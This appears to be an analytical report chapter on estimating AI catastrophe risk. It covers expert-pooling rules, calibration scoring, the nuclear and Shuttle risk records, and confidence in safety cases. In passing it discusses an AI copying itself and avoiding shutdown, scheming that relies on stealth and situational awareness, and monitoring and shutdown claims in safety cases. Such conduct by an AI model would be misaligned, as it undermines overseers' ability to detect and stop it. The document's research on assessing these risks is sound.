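Pooling can change a result far more than the choice of curve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes the institute's study of 22 people, which is the source of Lohn's example of a 250-fold disagreement. At the start of the study, the sceptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%.

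If a modeller had only these two estimates, 0.1% and 25%, the average would be about 12.6%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, or about 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.0183, which is a probability of about 1.8%, roughly one-seventh of the average.

The argument for averaging is strongest when one expert is right and we cannot tell which. An insurer might cover many different $1 billion losses, with a different pair of experts for each who put its probability at 0.1% and 25%. If each expert in a pair is right half the time, the insurer will pay out about $126 million per contract on average. If it set its premiums using the geometric mean, it would charge about $18 million and go bankrupt. SaferAI's simulation uses the same logic by giving every expert an equal chance of selection in each draw.

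Analysts should average experts' whole distributions, not the three numbers each expert gives. Suppose one expert's range is 20% to 30% and another's is 70% to 80%. Averaging the distributions produces two separate peaks. Averaging the ends produces a range of 45% to 55%, which is no wider than either original range and which both experts consider implausible. SaferAI's method paper describes a simple average of the estimates from experts simulated with a large language model, and this average hides disagreement in the same way.

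A drawback of averaging is that the result hardly depends on how low the lower estimate is. If the sceptics had strong evidence that the true risk was one in a million, the average would only fall from 12.55% to 12.5%, and it could go no lower while the other group stayed at 25%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.8% to 0.06%. But this sensitivity is also a weakness, because a single expert who answers "zero" makes the pooled probability zero.

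Lohn recommends geometric pooling, which he calls logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently. One of its advantages is a property called external Bayesianity, which means that it makes no difference whether the experts take account of new evidence before or after the analyst pools them. Suppose a discovery multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, and everyone accepts it. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 15% in either order. With averaging, it is 59% if the analyst pools first and then updates, but 39% if the experts update first. (Lohn describes the property as not depending on the order in which the analyst combines the experts. Ordinary averaging passes the test he describes, so it does not separate the two rules.)

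Neither rule is right for experts who have independent evidence. In Lohn's example, one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 15% and another at 20%, and combining the estimates with Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%, lower than either. Each expert has found separate reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely, and those reasons are stronger together. However, this calculation assumes that someone with no evidence would start at 50%. If the starting point were 1%, both experts would have found reasons for concern, and the same calculation would give 81%. Members of an IDEA panel share their evidence before the second round, so this method would count much of it several times.

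The median is attractive because one extreme answer cannot move it far. It works well when most experts roughly agree and a few are far away, but badly when experts split into two opposed camps. If all 11 sceptics gave lower estimates than all 11 concerned participants, the median of all 22 would be the midpoint between the highest sceptical estimate and the lowest concerned one, so it would depend on only two people. Adding a twelfth sceptic whose estimate was also below the concerned group's would move the median to the highest sceptical estimate.

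Multiplying medians can also give a total that matches no expert's view. Suppose three experts estimate 10 gangs making 400 attempts each, 20 gangs making 50 each, and 40 gangs making 100 each. Their totals are 4,000, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, so the median total is 4,000. But the median number of gangs times the median number of attempts per gang is 2,000. An analyst who wants a median should therefore calculate each expert's final result first, then take the median of those results. Even then, the median can be far below the expected damage. In SaferAI's results from human experts on the ransomware scenario, the mean was above the middle half of the draws.

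All of these rules can give some experts more weight than others. Performance weighting bases the weights on how well experts answer test questions whose answers the analyst already knows. If the sceptics earned three times the weight of the concerned group, the average would fall from 12.6% to 6.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.8% to 0.4%. The argument for performance weighting is that experts differ in skill, and equal weights let a careless answer count as much as a careful one. SaferAI weighted its nine experts equally, including one who apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value a third of it for a factor that AI was supposed to increase.

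Test questions that resemble the real ones are hard to find. Cybersecurity has some, such as the share of ransomware victims who pay, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes on which to test forecasters. As a substitute, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as someone who knows their view is unusual might do. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. But weighting experts by this correlation would reward them for deferring to the group, and as the team points out, the whole group could be far from the truth.

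Averaging the distributions is the most defensible default for estimating expected damage, because the expected value has to include the possibility that the more worried expert is right. However, the resulting 12.6% is not a good description of what the experts think, since neither group holds that view. When the pooling rule changes the answer sevenfold, a modeller should also publish each group's result separately, so that readers can see how much each group contributes to the total.

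The rule for combining estimates matters less when experts disagree less. If one expert says 40% and another 60%, both the average and the geometric mean of odds are 50%. Murray and colleagues found that their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The choice of curve also matters most for quantities, so rerunning the model with different choices for these few inputs would show most of the analyst's effect on the result.

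### What eight weeks of discussion changed

If discussion brought experts' estimates closer together, the pooling rule would matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related fields, and the concerned group had 11 such experts. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

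After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%, still about 170 times higher. The average of the two medians fell from 12.6% to 10.1%, and the geometric mean of odds fell from 1.8% to 1.7%, so eight weeks of work affected the pooled figure far less than the choice of pooling rule did. Many participants also said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

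Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Resolving one of the best cruxes the participants found would, on average, close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. A strong crux for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations of this kind, and were less willing than the concerned group to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

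The groups agreed on much of the rest. Both gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how quickly. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals went extinct after humans arrived.

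The disagreement almost disappeared when the question covered a longer period and a wider set of harms. For the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Both the average and the geometric mean of odds are about 35%. So the sevenfold difference between pooling rules came partly from asking about 2100, by which time one group expected most of the danger to have arrived and the other expected very little of it. A modeller would learn more by asking separately about the timing and the eventual outcome than by only pooling the answers about 2100.

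The study does not show how common either view is. The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned group through the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project. They also made the two groups equal in size by design. If they had recruited 18 sceptics and 4 concerned participants, each holding their group's median view, the average of the starting estimates would have been 4.6% instead of 12.6%. An analyst's choice of whom to ask therefore also affects the result, and no pooling rule can correct for it.

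Limited agreement is not unusual in this kind of project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers. SaferAI's experts discussed narrower questions with more relevant data, so they may have had a better chance of resolving their differences, but they had only one workshop to do so.

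Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter-term questions will have answers by 2030. Analysts can then compare the two groups' accuracy and perhaps weight the groups accordingly. The institute leaves open how much accuracy on AI questions by 2030 should count in favour of a forecast for 2100.

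## How accurate have experts' ranges been?

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that when people give ranges that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, the ranges typically contain it about half the time. Some ways of asking reduce the problem, and combining several experts' ranges usually gives much better results than using one expert's. But most of this evidence concerns quantities that someone could later look up. AI risk models also need probabilities for events that have never happened, and there is much less evidence on how accurately experts estimate those.

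### Coverage experiments

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges on almanac-style quantities, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States in a year. The students' 98% ranges should have missed about 2% of the true values, but they missed around 40%. Feedback reduced this to roughly 20%. Later researchers also found that people's ranges were too narrow, both on general knowledge questions and in forecasts of real quantities, according to *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*.

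Results from students guessing at egg production may not apply to security professionals estimating the success rate of an attack. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether expertise helps by asking IT professionals and students in San Diego for ranges on questions about both the IT industry and the students' university. The two groups were about equally overconfident. The professionals' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain it more often, but they were also narrower, so the two groups' ranges contained the truth about equally often.

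The best evidence for the four-question format that SaferAI uses comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). In three studies, professionals judged quantities in their own fields. Two groups, of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Earlier research had found much larger shortfalls.

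In two of the studies, the team compared the four-question format with the three-question one. In the three-question format, the researcher sets the confidence level and the expert gives the two ends of the range and a best guess. The fourth question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing. Measured coverage also depends partly on the rule for rescaling ranges to a common confidence level.

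A modeller could also ask experts for 70% ranges instead of 90% ranges, and trust them more. David Budescu and Ning Du found in 2007 that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right, and their 50% ranges were too wide. But using 70% ranges would leave 30% of the probability outside the range instead of 10%, and the modeller's choice of curve would determine how that 30% was spread.

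### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, a way to test experts before relying on them. Analysts ask each expert two kinds of questions. Target questions are the ones the study needs answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.

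For every question, the expert gives a 5% point, a 50% point and a 95% point. The middle number of this three-point estimate is a median rather than a most likely value, or mode. Analysts can score all three numbers because the expert has said how often the truth should fall on each side of them. SaferAI's best guesses are modes, which involve no such claim, so analysts can test only the ends of its ranges this way.

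The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below the range, 45% between the low point and the median, 45% between the median and the high point, and 5% above the range. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure how far the actual shares are from these with the statistic

2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

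where *N* is the number of questions, *s* is the share of true values that fell in a band, *p* is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four bands.

Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and three true values fall below the range, two in each of the inner bands, and three above the range. Each outer band contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.05) = 0.538, and each inner band contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.45) = −0.162. The four contributions add up to 0.751, and multiplying by 2 × 10 gives 15.0. Analysts compare this with the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability, or p-value, is about 0.002 (roughly 1 in 500), and it is the expert's calibration score.

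| Below the range | Low point to median | Median to high point | Above the range | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the last row has perfect coverage, with all ten true values inside the ranges, but gets the worst score because every median was too high. Real panels make this kind of mistake. On a panel about how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the experts' pooled distribution. Coverage alone would miss this kind of error, which would push a risk model's expected damage up or down even if every range contained the truth.

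Experts could achieve good coverage by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's method also gives them an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Information scores usually differ by a factor of about three within a panel, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. If one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.002 and 2, the second gets less than 1% of the weight. Analysts give no weight to experts below a certain calibration score, and they choose the cutoff that gives the pooled distribution the best score.

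### How the panels did

These studies are the largest body of evidence on professionals judging questions in their own fields, from volcanoes and air traffic control to food poisoning. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected 49 studies completed since 2006, with 516 experts and 6,508 answers to calibration questions. Only 133 of the experts, about a quarter, had a calibration score above 0.05. If all 516 had been well calibrated, about 490 should have scored above 0.05.

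The test is not especially strict, either. Most panels used only about ten calibration questions, so even a fairly overconfident expert can pass. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, calculate the odds for a test that simply counts misses. A well-calibrated expert who gives 90% ranges for ten questions has a 7% chance of missing three or more, so someone whose ranges contained the truth only seven times would still pass at the 5% level. The chance of missing four or more is about 1%, and the chance of missing five or more is 0.2%.

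Pooling experts' whole distributions helps a great deal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists results for 33 of the studies. When analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights, the pooled distribution's statistical accuracy score was below 0.05 in only one study, compared with 18 when they averaged the experts' low, middle and high points. Averaging whole distributions preserves the disagreement between experts, which widens the pooled range enough to compensate for individual ranges that are too narrow.

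This favours SaferAI's method of pooling human experts' estimates over the simple average it describes for simulated experts. Pooling would help less with a panel of two or three people who think alike, because they would disagree too little to widen the range.

A panel can score poorly even when its experts are weighted equally. In the 45 earlier studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, the equally weighted pool scored 0.05 or less in seven. On a panel of four experts who estimated how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every pool scored about 0.0001. The reviewers checked the questions and the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to the small panel and bad luck.

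Good calibration does not guarantee useful knowledge either. One panel of traders estimated the next day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange. Their pooled estimates were well calibrated, scoring 0.95, but the traders predicted the price no better than a simple historical average.

### Does weighting by performance work?

Much of the dispute over Cooke's approach is about whether high scorers are better or just lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel. For a panel of 15, they randomly assigned the 15 answers to each question to 15 imaginary experts, scored the imaginary panel, and repeated this a thousand times. If the real experts differed only by luck, about two or three of the 49 studies would have a real panel whose average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. This happened in 20 studies, so some experts are persistently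 better calibrated than others, at least across the questions in one session.

Another objection is that analysts set the weights and test the pool on the same questions, which makes the method look better than it is. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of each panel's calibration questions and tested the pool on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the larger set of 49. The score multiplies calibration by information, and performance weights won because their ranges were much narrower. On calibration alone, they did worse on the held-back questions, averaging 0.43 in the larger set against 0.54 for equal weights.

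For most purposes that is a good trade-off. An official deciding how high to build a dike benefits from a narrower range that is nearly as reliable. The trade-off is less attractive when the worst mistake is to exclude the true value, as in a model of catastrophic risk, and one could then reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke and Goossens see "no scientific objection" to equal weights, provided that the pooled distribution is acceptably calibrated.

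Independent researchers found weaker support for performance weighting when they removed one question at a time and tested whether the experts' combined estimates could predict its answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant advantage across 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they use a coin example to explain why.

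Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight, and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails and uses the other nine tosses to predict it, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives heads 68% and tails only 32%. The same happens with every toss, because removing a result always shifts weight towards the expert who thought it less likely. Over ten tosses, the test makes the pool look about a hundred times worse than it is. This example shows that the test is biased against performance weights, but not how large their advantage would be in a fair test.

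With so few questions, the weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of how melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the set. The reviewers concede that tests of this kind support the method in general but not the weights in any particular study.

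Clients sometimes object to giving an expert no weight, and Cooke and Goossens tell them that the other experts have already contributed what that person knows. This may be true of volcanologists with similar training, but it would not be true if a test gave no weight to everyone who is worried about AI, or to everyone who is sceptical, because the two groups reason from different starting points. Cooke created the method and wrote or co-wrote all the main reviews of it. The data are public, though, and an independent check on the held-back questions would be more persuasive than another review.

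### Are there test questions for AI catastrophe?

The quality of performance weights depends on the calibration questions. Cooke and Goossens reject general knowledge questions because they do not predict how well experts will do in their own field. TU Delft's course on the method suggests taking questions from official reports that are not public, so that experts cannot have read the answers. Even then, a question can be a poor test of expertise. For a panel on space debris, analysts asked experts how many tracked pieces entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers fluctuated, so their scores showed only that they had not memorised the figures.

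Cooke and Goossens use three examples to explain when expert judgement is suitable. It isn't needed for the speed of light, because physicists have measured it. Nobody can be an expert on the behaviour of a god, because there are no relevant measurements. Expert judgement is suitable for estimating how poisonous a substance is to humans. Researchers cannot ethically measure this, but they have data from other species that experts can learn from and be tested on.

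Parts of an AI risk model resemble the poison case. For the ransomware scenario, analysts could ask experts what share of victims pay and how often a team of hired testers got their code to run at a client's firm. There is also some precedent, as one of the early panels had 13 information security experts answer ten calibration questions. The equally weighted pool scored 0.80 for calibration and the performance-weighted pool 0.71, both good scores.

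Questions about hostile human behaviour may be harder. In the collection of 49 studies, the best-calibrated expert on the political violence panel scored worse than the best-calibrated expert on almost every other panel. The terrorism panel was also near the bottom. By contrast, the equally weighted pool scored a respectable 0.41 on a panel about how many people would fall ill from different doses of bioterror agents. These are only a few panels, and their questions may have differed in difficulty. But the pattern fits a warning Colson and Cooke take from Morgan that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit if an outcome depends heavily on what people choose to do. The numbers of gangs and attacks depend more on people's choices than the success rate of malicious code does.

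AI benchmarks provide many questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, used them to test panels of experts simulated by a language model. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the panels' estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.87 to 0.95.

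A high correlation is encouraging, but it does not mean that the ranges are wide enough. An expert whose estimates were all half the true value would have a perfect correlation and poor coverage. Filling a gap in a table of scores is also much easier than estimating how many more companies criminals would break into with a new AI system. On one benchmark, simply using the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

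The same researchers compared their results with two panels of human experts, whose estimates differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. Whatever the true values were, the two panels' errors must add up to at least 16.6 points on average, so at least one panel was wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more.

Good calibration questions are much harder to find for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Analysts could ask how often a system will disobey instructions in an upcoming test, but an expert who predicts this well might have no special insight into whether a more capable system could take over. Cooke and Goossens say that if no relevant test questions exist, analysts should aim for something more modest than a scientifically validated pool. They could take a census, which reports the spread of views in a field, or seek a political consensus, which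 gives each interested group an agreed share of the weight. Either could be useful for AI, as long as the modeller does not present the result as a measurement of the risk.

### Reactors and the Space Shuttle

Calibration questions can test whether experts' 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten, but not whether an event they give a one-in-ten-thousand chance is really that rare. The closest evidence on that comes from industries that estimated the risk of rare accidents and then operated for decades.

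The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen broke accidents down into chains of failures, estimated the probability of each failure from data and expert judgement, and combined the estimates. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary graphs gave the uncertainty in accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction. According to Colson and Cooke, the study was the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, and it revealed large differences between experts.

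In 1978, a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the error bounds were greatly understated. The group still thought that the study's method of breaking accidents into steps was the best available and that regulators should use it more. In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

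Whether the record since then contradicts the estimate depends on whether we count melted cores or accidents. Apart from a few cases of limited fuel damage, five commercial reactor cores have melted since 1975: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 implies about one melted core. If melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead, there have been three, and the chance of three or more is about 8%.

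Even this comparison is unfair, because the study analysed two American reactors and did not cover Chernobyl's very different design. American reactors have had one core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 22%. The American record is therefore compatible with the estimate, but also with a risk several times higher, so half a century of operation by a large industry has not settled whether the central figure was right.

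The commission's next major study, NUREG-1150, appeared in final form in 1990 and covered five plants. Its analysts responded to the criticism by making expert judgement more formal. They trained experts in giving probabilities, had them review and discuss the evidence, questioned them individually, recorded their reasons and pooled the answers with equal weights. They also used simulation to carry the uncertainty through the calculation. Lorenz and Fritz describe a project that took several years and involved several hundred experts and hundreds of parameters.

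A formal procedure makes estimates easier to check, but does not by itself make them accurate. In the 1990s, American and European regulators ran seven further panels on the consequences of nuclear accidents, such as how radioactive material spreads and how it affects health. The panels included calibration questions, which have known answers, so the regulators could find out which panels had done badly. Cooke and Goossens report that combining the experts' estimates with equal weights gave a calibration score of 0.001 or less on three of the seven panels. SaferAI's elicitation procedure resembles these studies in many ways, but SaferAI did not score its experts on questions with known answers.

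The Space Shuttle provides a harsher test because it flew and failed often enough to rule out some of the estimates. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated it, found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, had been lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68.

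If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million, compared with about 39% if the engineers had been right. The record therefore refutes the managers' estimate and fits the engineers' well. The average risk per flight could still have been much lower or higher than the engineers estimated, since its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

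The past failure rate would have been a better guide than the managers' judgement. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Some were early failures of new designs, and the officer thought that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. The managers' number implied that the shuttle was thousands of times safer than earlier rockets. Nobody has a comparable count for AI catastrophes, so a similarly unrealistic estimate would be harder to spot.

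The managers also misread the warnings they had. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several flights before Challenger, but managers treated the damage as acceptable because those shuttles had returned safely. Beard and colleagues discuss a proposal by the risk analyst Gordon Woo to take account of near misses like these, because very rare events are underrepresented in historical data. Analysts could do the same with AI incidents that almost caused serious harm. This would reduce their reliance on expert judgement, but they would still need it to decide how close each incident came to causing that harm.

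### Forecasts about AI

The largest test of forecasters on AI risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on different risks. They made forecasts for the next few years, 2050 and 2100, and exchanged arguments in teams. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

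The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for the long-term questions they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. There is some evidence that people who are good at this also make accurate short-term forecasts, but none for forecasts decades ahead. A forecaster who was alone in correctly seeing a danger would not be rewarded for predicting that others would see it too.

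In 2025, the institute checked the forecasts on questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave about a 2% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

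The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost about $60 million to train. The experts were closer on both this question and the Olympiad question, but on the Olympiad they made the same kind of error as the superforecasters.

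More recent forecasts have had a similar problem. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Because this error is in one direction, raising the upper end of the range would help more than widening it at both ends.

SaferAI's approach avoids part of this problem because its experts assume that a system can solve a certain task and do not have to predict when one will. But their estimates also depend on what else such a system can do, and experts who are repeatedly surprised by new systems may underestimate that. Modellers could check for this by giving experts a new system's results on one benchmark and asking them to predict its results on another.

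The evidence does not show that forecasters who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk of catastrophe. In the 2025 check, accuracy on near-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk. The sceptical and concerned groups in the institute's later study disagreed mainly about what would happen after AI surpassed humans. A forecaster's accuracy about AI progress in mathematics does not show whether they are right about the danger of a powerful AI system killing everyone.

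Estimates of small probabilities are also unusually sensitive to how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public about the risk of extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Wording probably affects experts less, but nobody has shown that it doesn't affect them, and any resulting error would affect every panel member who read the same question. Researchers could detect the error by giving different experts different wordings, though they could not tell which answer was right.

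Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If humanity reached 2100 without an AI-caused extinction, the result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because their median gave that outcome a 99.62% chance and the AI experts' median gave it 97%. To favour the superforecasters by 2 to 1, we would need to observe about 26 independent worlds like ours, all of which avoided such an extinction.

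## What happens to confidence when many estimates are combined?

Confidence falls quickly when a conclusion depends on every estimate being right. If an expert gives ten 90% ranges and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten contain their true values is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the expert would have to be about 99.5% sure of each.

A risk model can still work with some wrong inputs, as long as its output range is right. Suppose a model multiplies ten quantities, each with a lognormal curve and a 90% range that runs from half the median to twice the median. If the errors are unrelated, estimates that are too high partly cancel estimates that are too low. The 90% range for the product then runs from about a ninth of its median to nine times its median. That range contains the true value nine times in ten, even though an average of one in ten input ranges does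 not.

Conversely, the output range can miss the true product even when every input range contains its true value. Suppose all ten true values are 1.4 times their medians, which is within the input ranges. The true product is then 29 times the model's median, far outside the output range. Whether errors tend to go in the same direction therefore matters as much as how many input ranges are right.

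### Safety cases need every part to hold

Confidence falls most in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI system would not add to the risk of cyberattacks. Part of the argument is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five days, and the shutdown to take no more than one day.

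For illustration, the team gave these three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 43%. But the same staff and budget might be responsible for all of them, so they could fail together. In the best case, the two stronger claims fail only when the weakest one does, and the chance that all three hold is 60%. In the worst case, the failures never overlap, so their probabilities of 40%, 10% and 20% add up to 70%, and the chance that all three hold is 30%.

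The argument also relies on four assumptions that connect the claims and the evidence, making seven parts. With the team's example values for all seven, multiplying gives an overall confidence of about 20%, and adding up the doubts gives a minimum of zero. With either method, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but only multiplying does, because the minimum from adding up the doubts holds however the parts are related.

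Confidence of 99.3% would be hard to justify for a judgement about how staff will respond to an attack nobody has seen before. By the rule of three, showing that judgements of a certain kind are right 99.3% of the time would require about 430 of them with no errors.

Complete safety cases are also much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) examines six published cases, which average 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. If a conclusion depended on 110 independent pieces of evidence all being sound, 99.3% confidence in each would give only 46% confidence in the conclusion, and reaching 95% would require 99.95% in each. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying a numerical method to a case of about this size would take 13 to 26 hours, which is practical. But they allow an average of five minutes for each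 judgement about a piece of evidence, which is too little time for anyone to establish 99.95% confidence.

These calculations also tend to give more thorough cases lower confidence, because every claim a developer adds brings some doubt with it. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues used, let analysts raise the figure by hand when a case proceeds in small, well-justified steps. This is sensible, but the result then depends on the analyst's overall impression of the case. Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution about absolute figures and think such figures are mainly suitable for less critical systems.

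A developer can regain confidence by finding several arguments for the same claim. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has a similar structure. DeepMind argues that an AI system with goals its developers did not intend would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, so showing that Gemini lacks either one would be enough.

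However, both routes depend on the premise that severe harm requires these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. If we are only 80% confident in the premise, no test of Gemini's stealth or awareness can raise our confidence in the argument above 80%.

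The reviewers published verbal ratings of the strength of the evidence instead of numbers, because the likelihoods were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They rated the test results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities in the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts DeepMind's argument into a new safety case for a company named RobotCorp, but gives no confidence figure because the case is still too immature.

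### Does simulation solve the problem?

Murray and colleagues believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation let them make overall claims with high confidence despite these difficulties. They are right that a model can support a more modest claim than a typical safety case. A claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk needs every part of the argument to hold, whereas a claim that there is at most a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage can survive several wrong estimates. The modeller can make the second claim more likely to be true by raising either number, but this also makes it less precise. Almost anyone could be confident that damage will be more than $1 and less than $100 trillion, but that range is too wide to help with a decision.

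Simulation also lets independent errors partly cancel. To see how much independence matters, suppose an attack has five steps, each with an estimated success rate of 20/50/90. If 20% and 90% are treated as the minimum and maximum, each step has a PERT mean of 51.7%. The table compares two assumptions about how the steps' uncertainties are related.

| | Uncertainties are independent | Uncertainties move together |
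|---|---|---|
| Mean chance that the attack succeeds | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 90% range | About 1% to 8% | About 0.3% to 22% |

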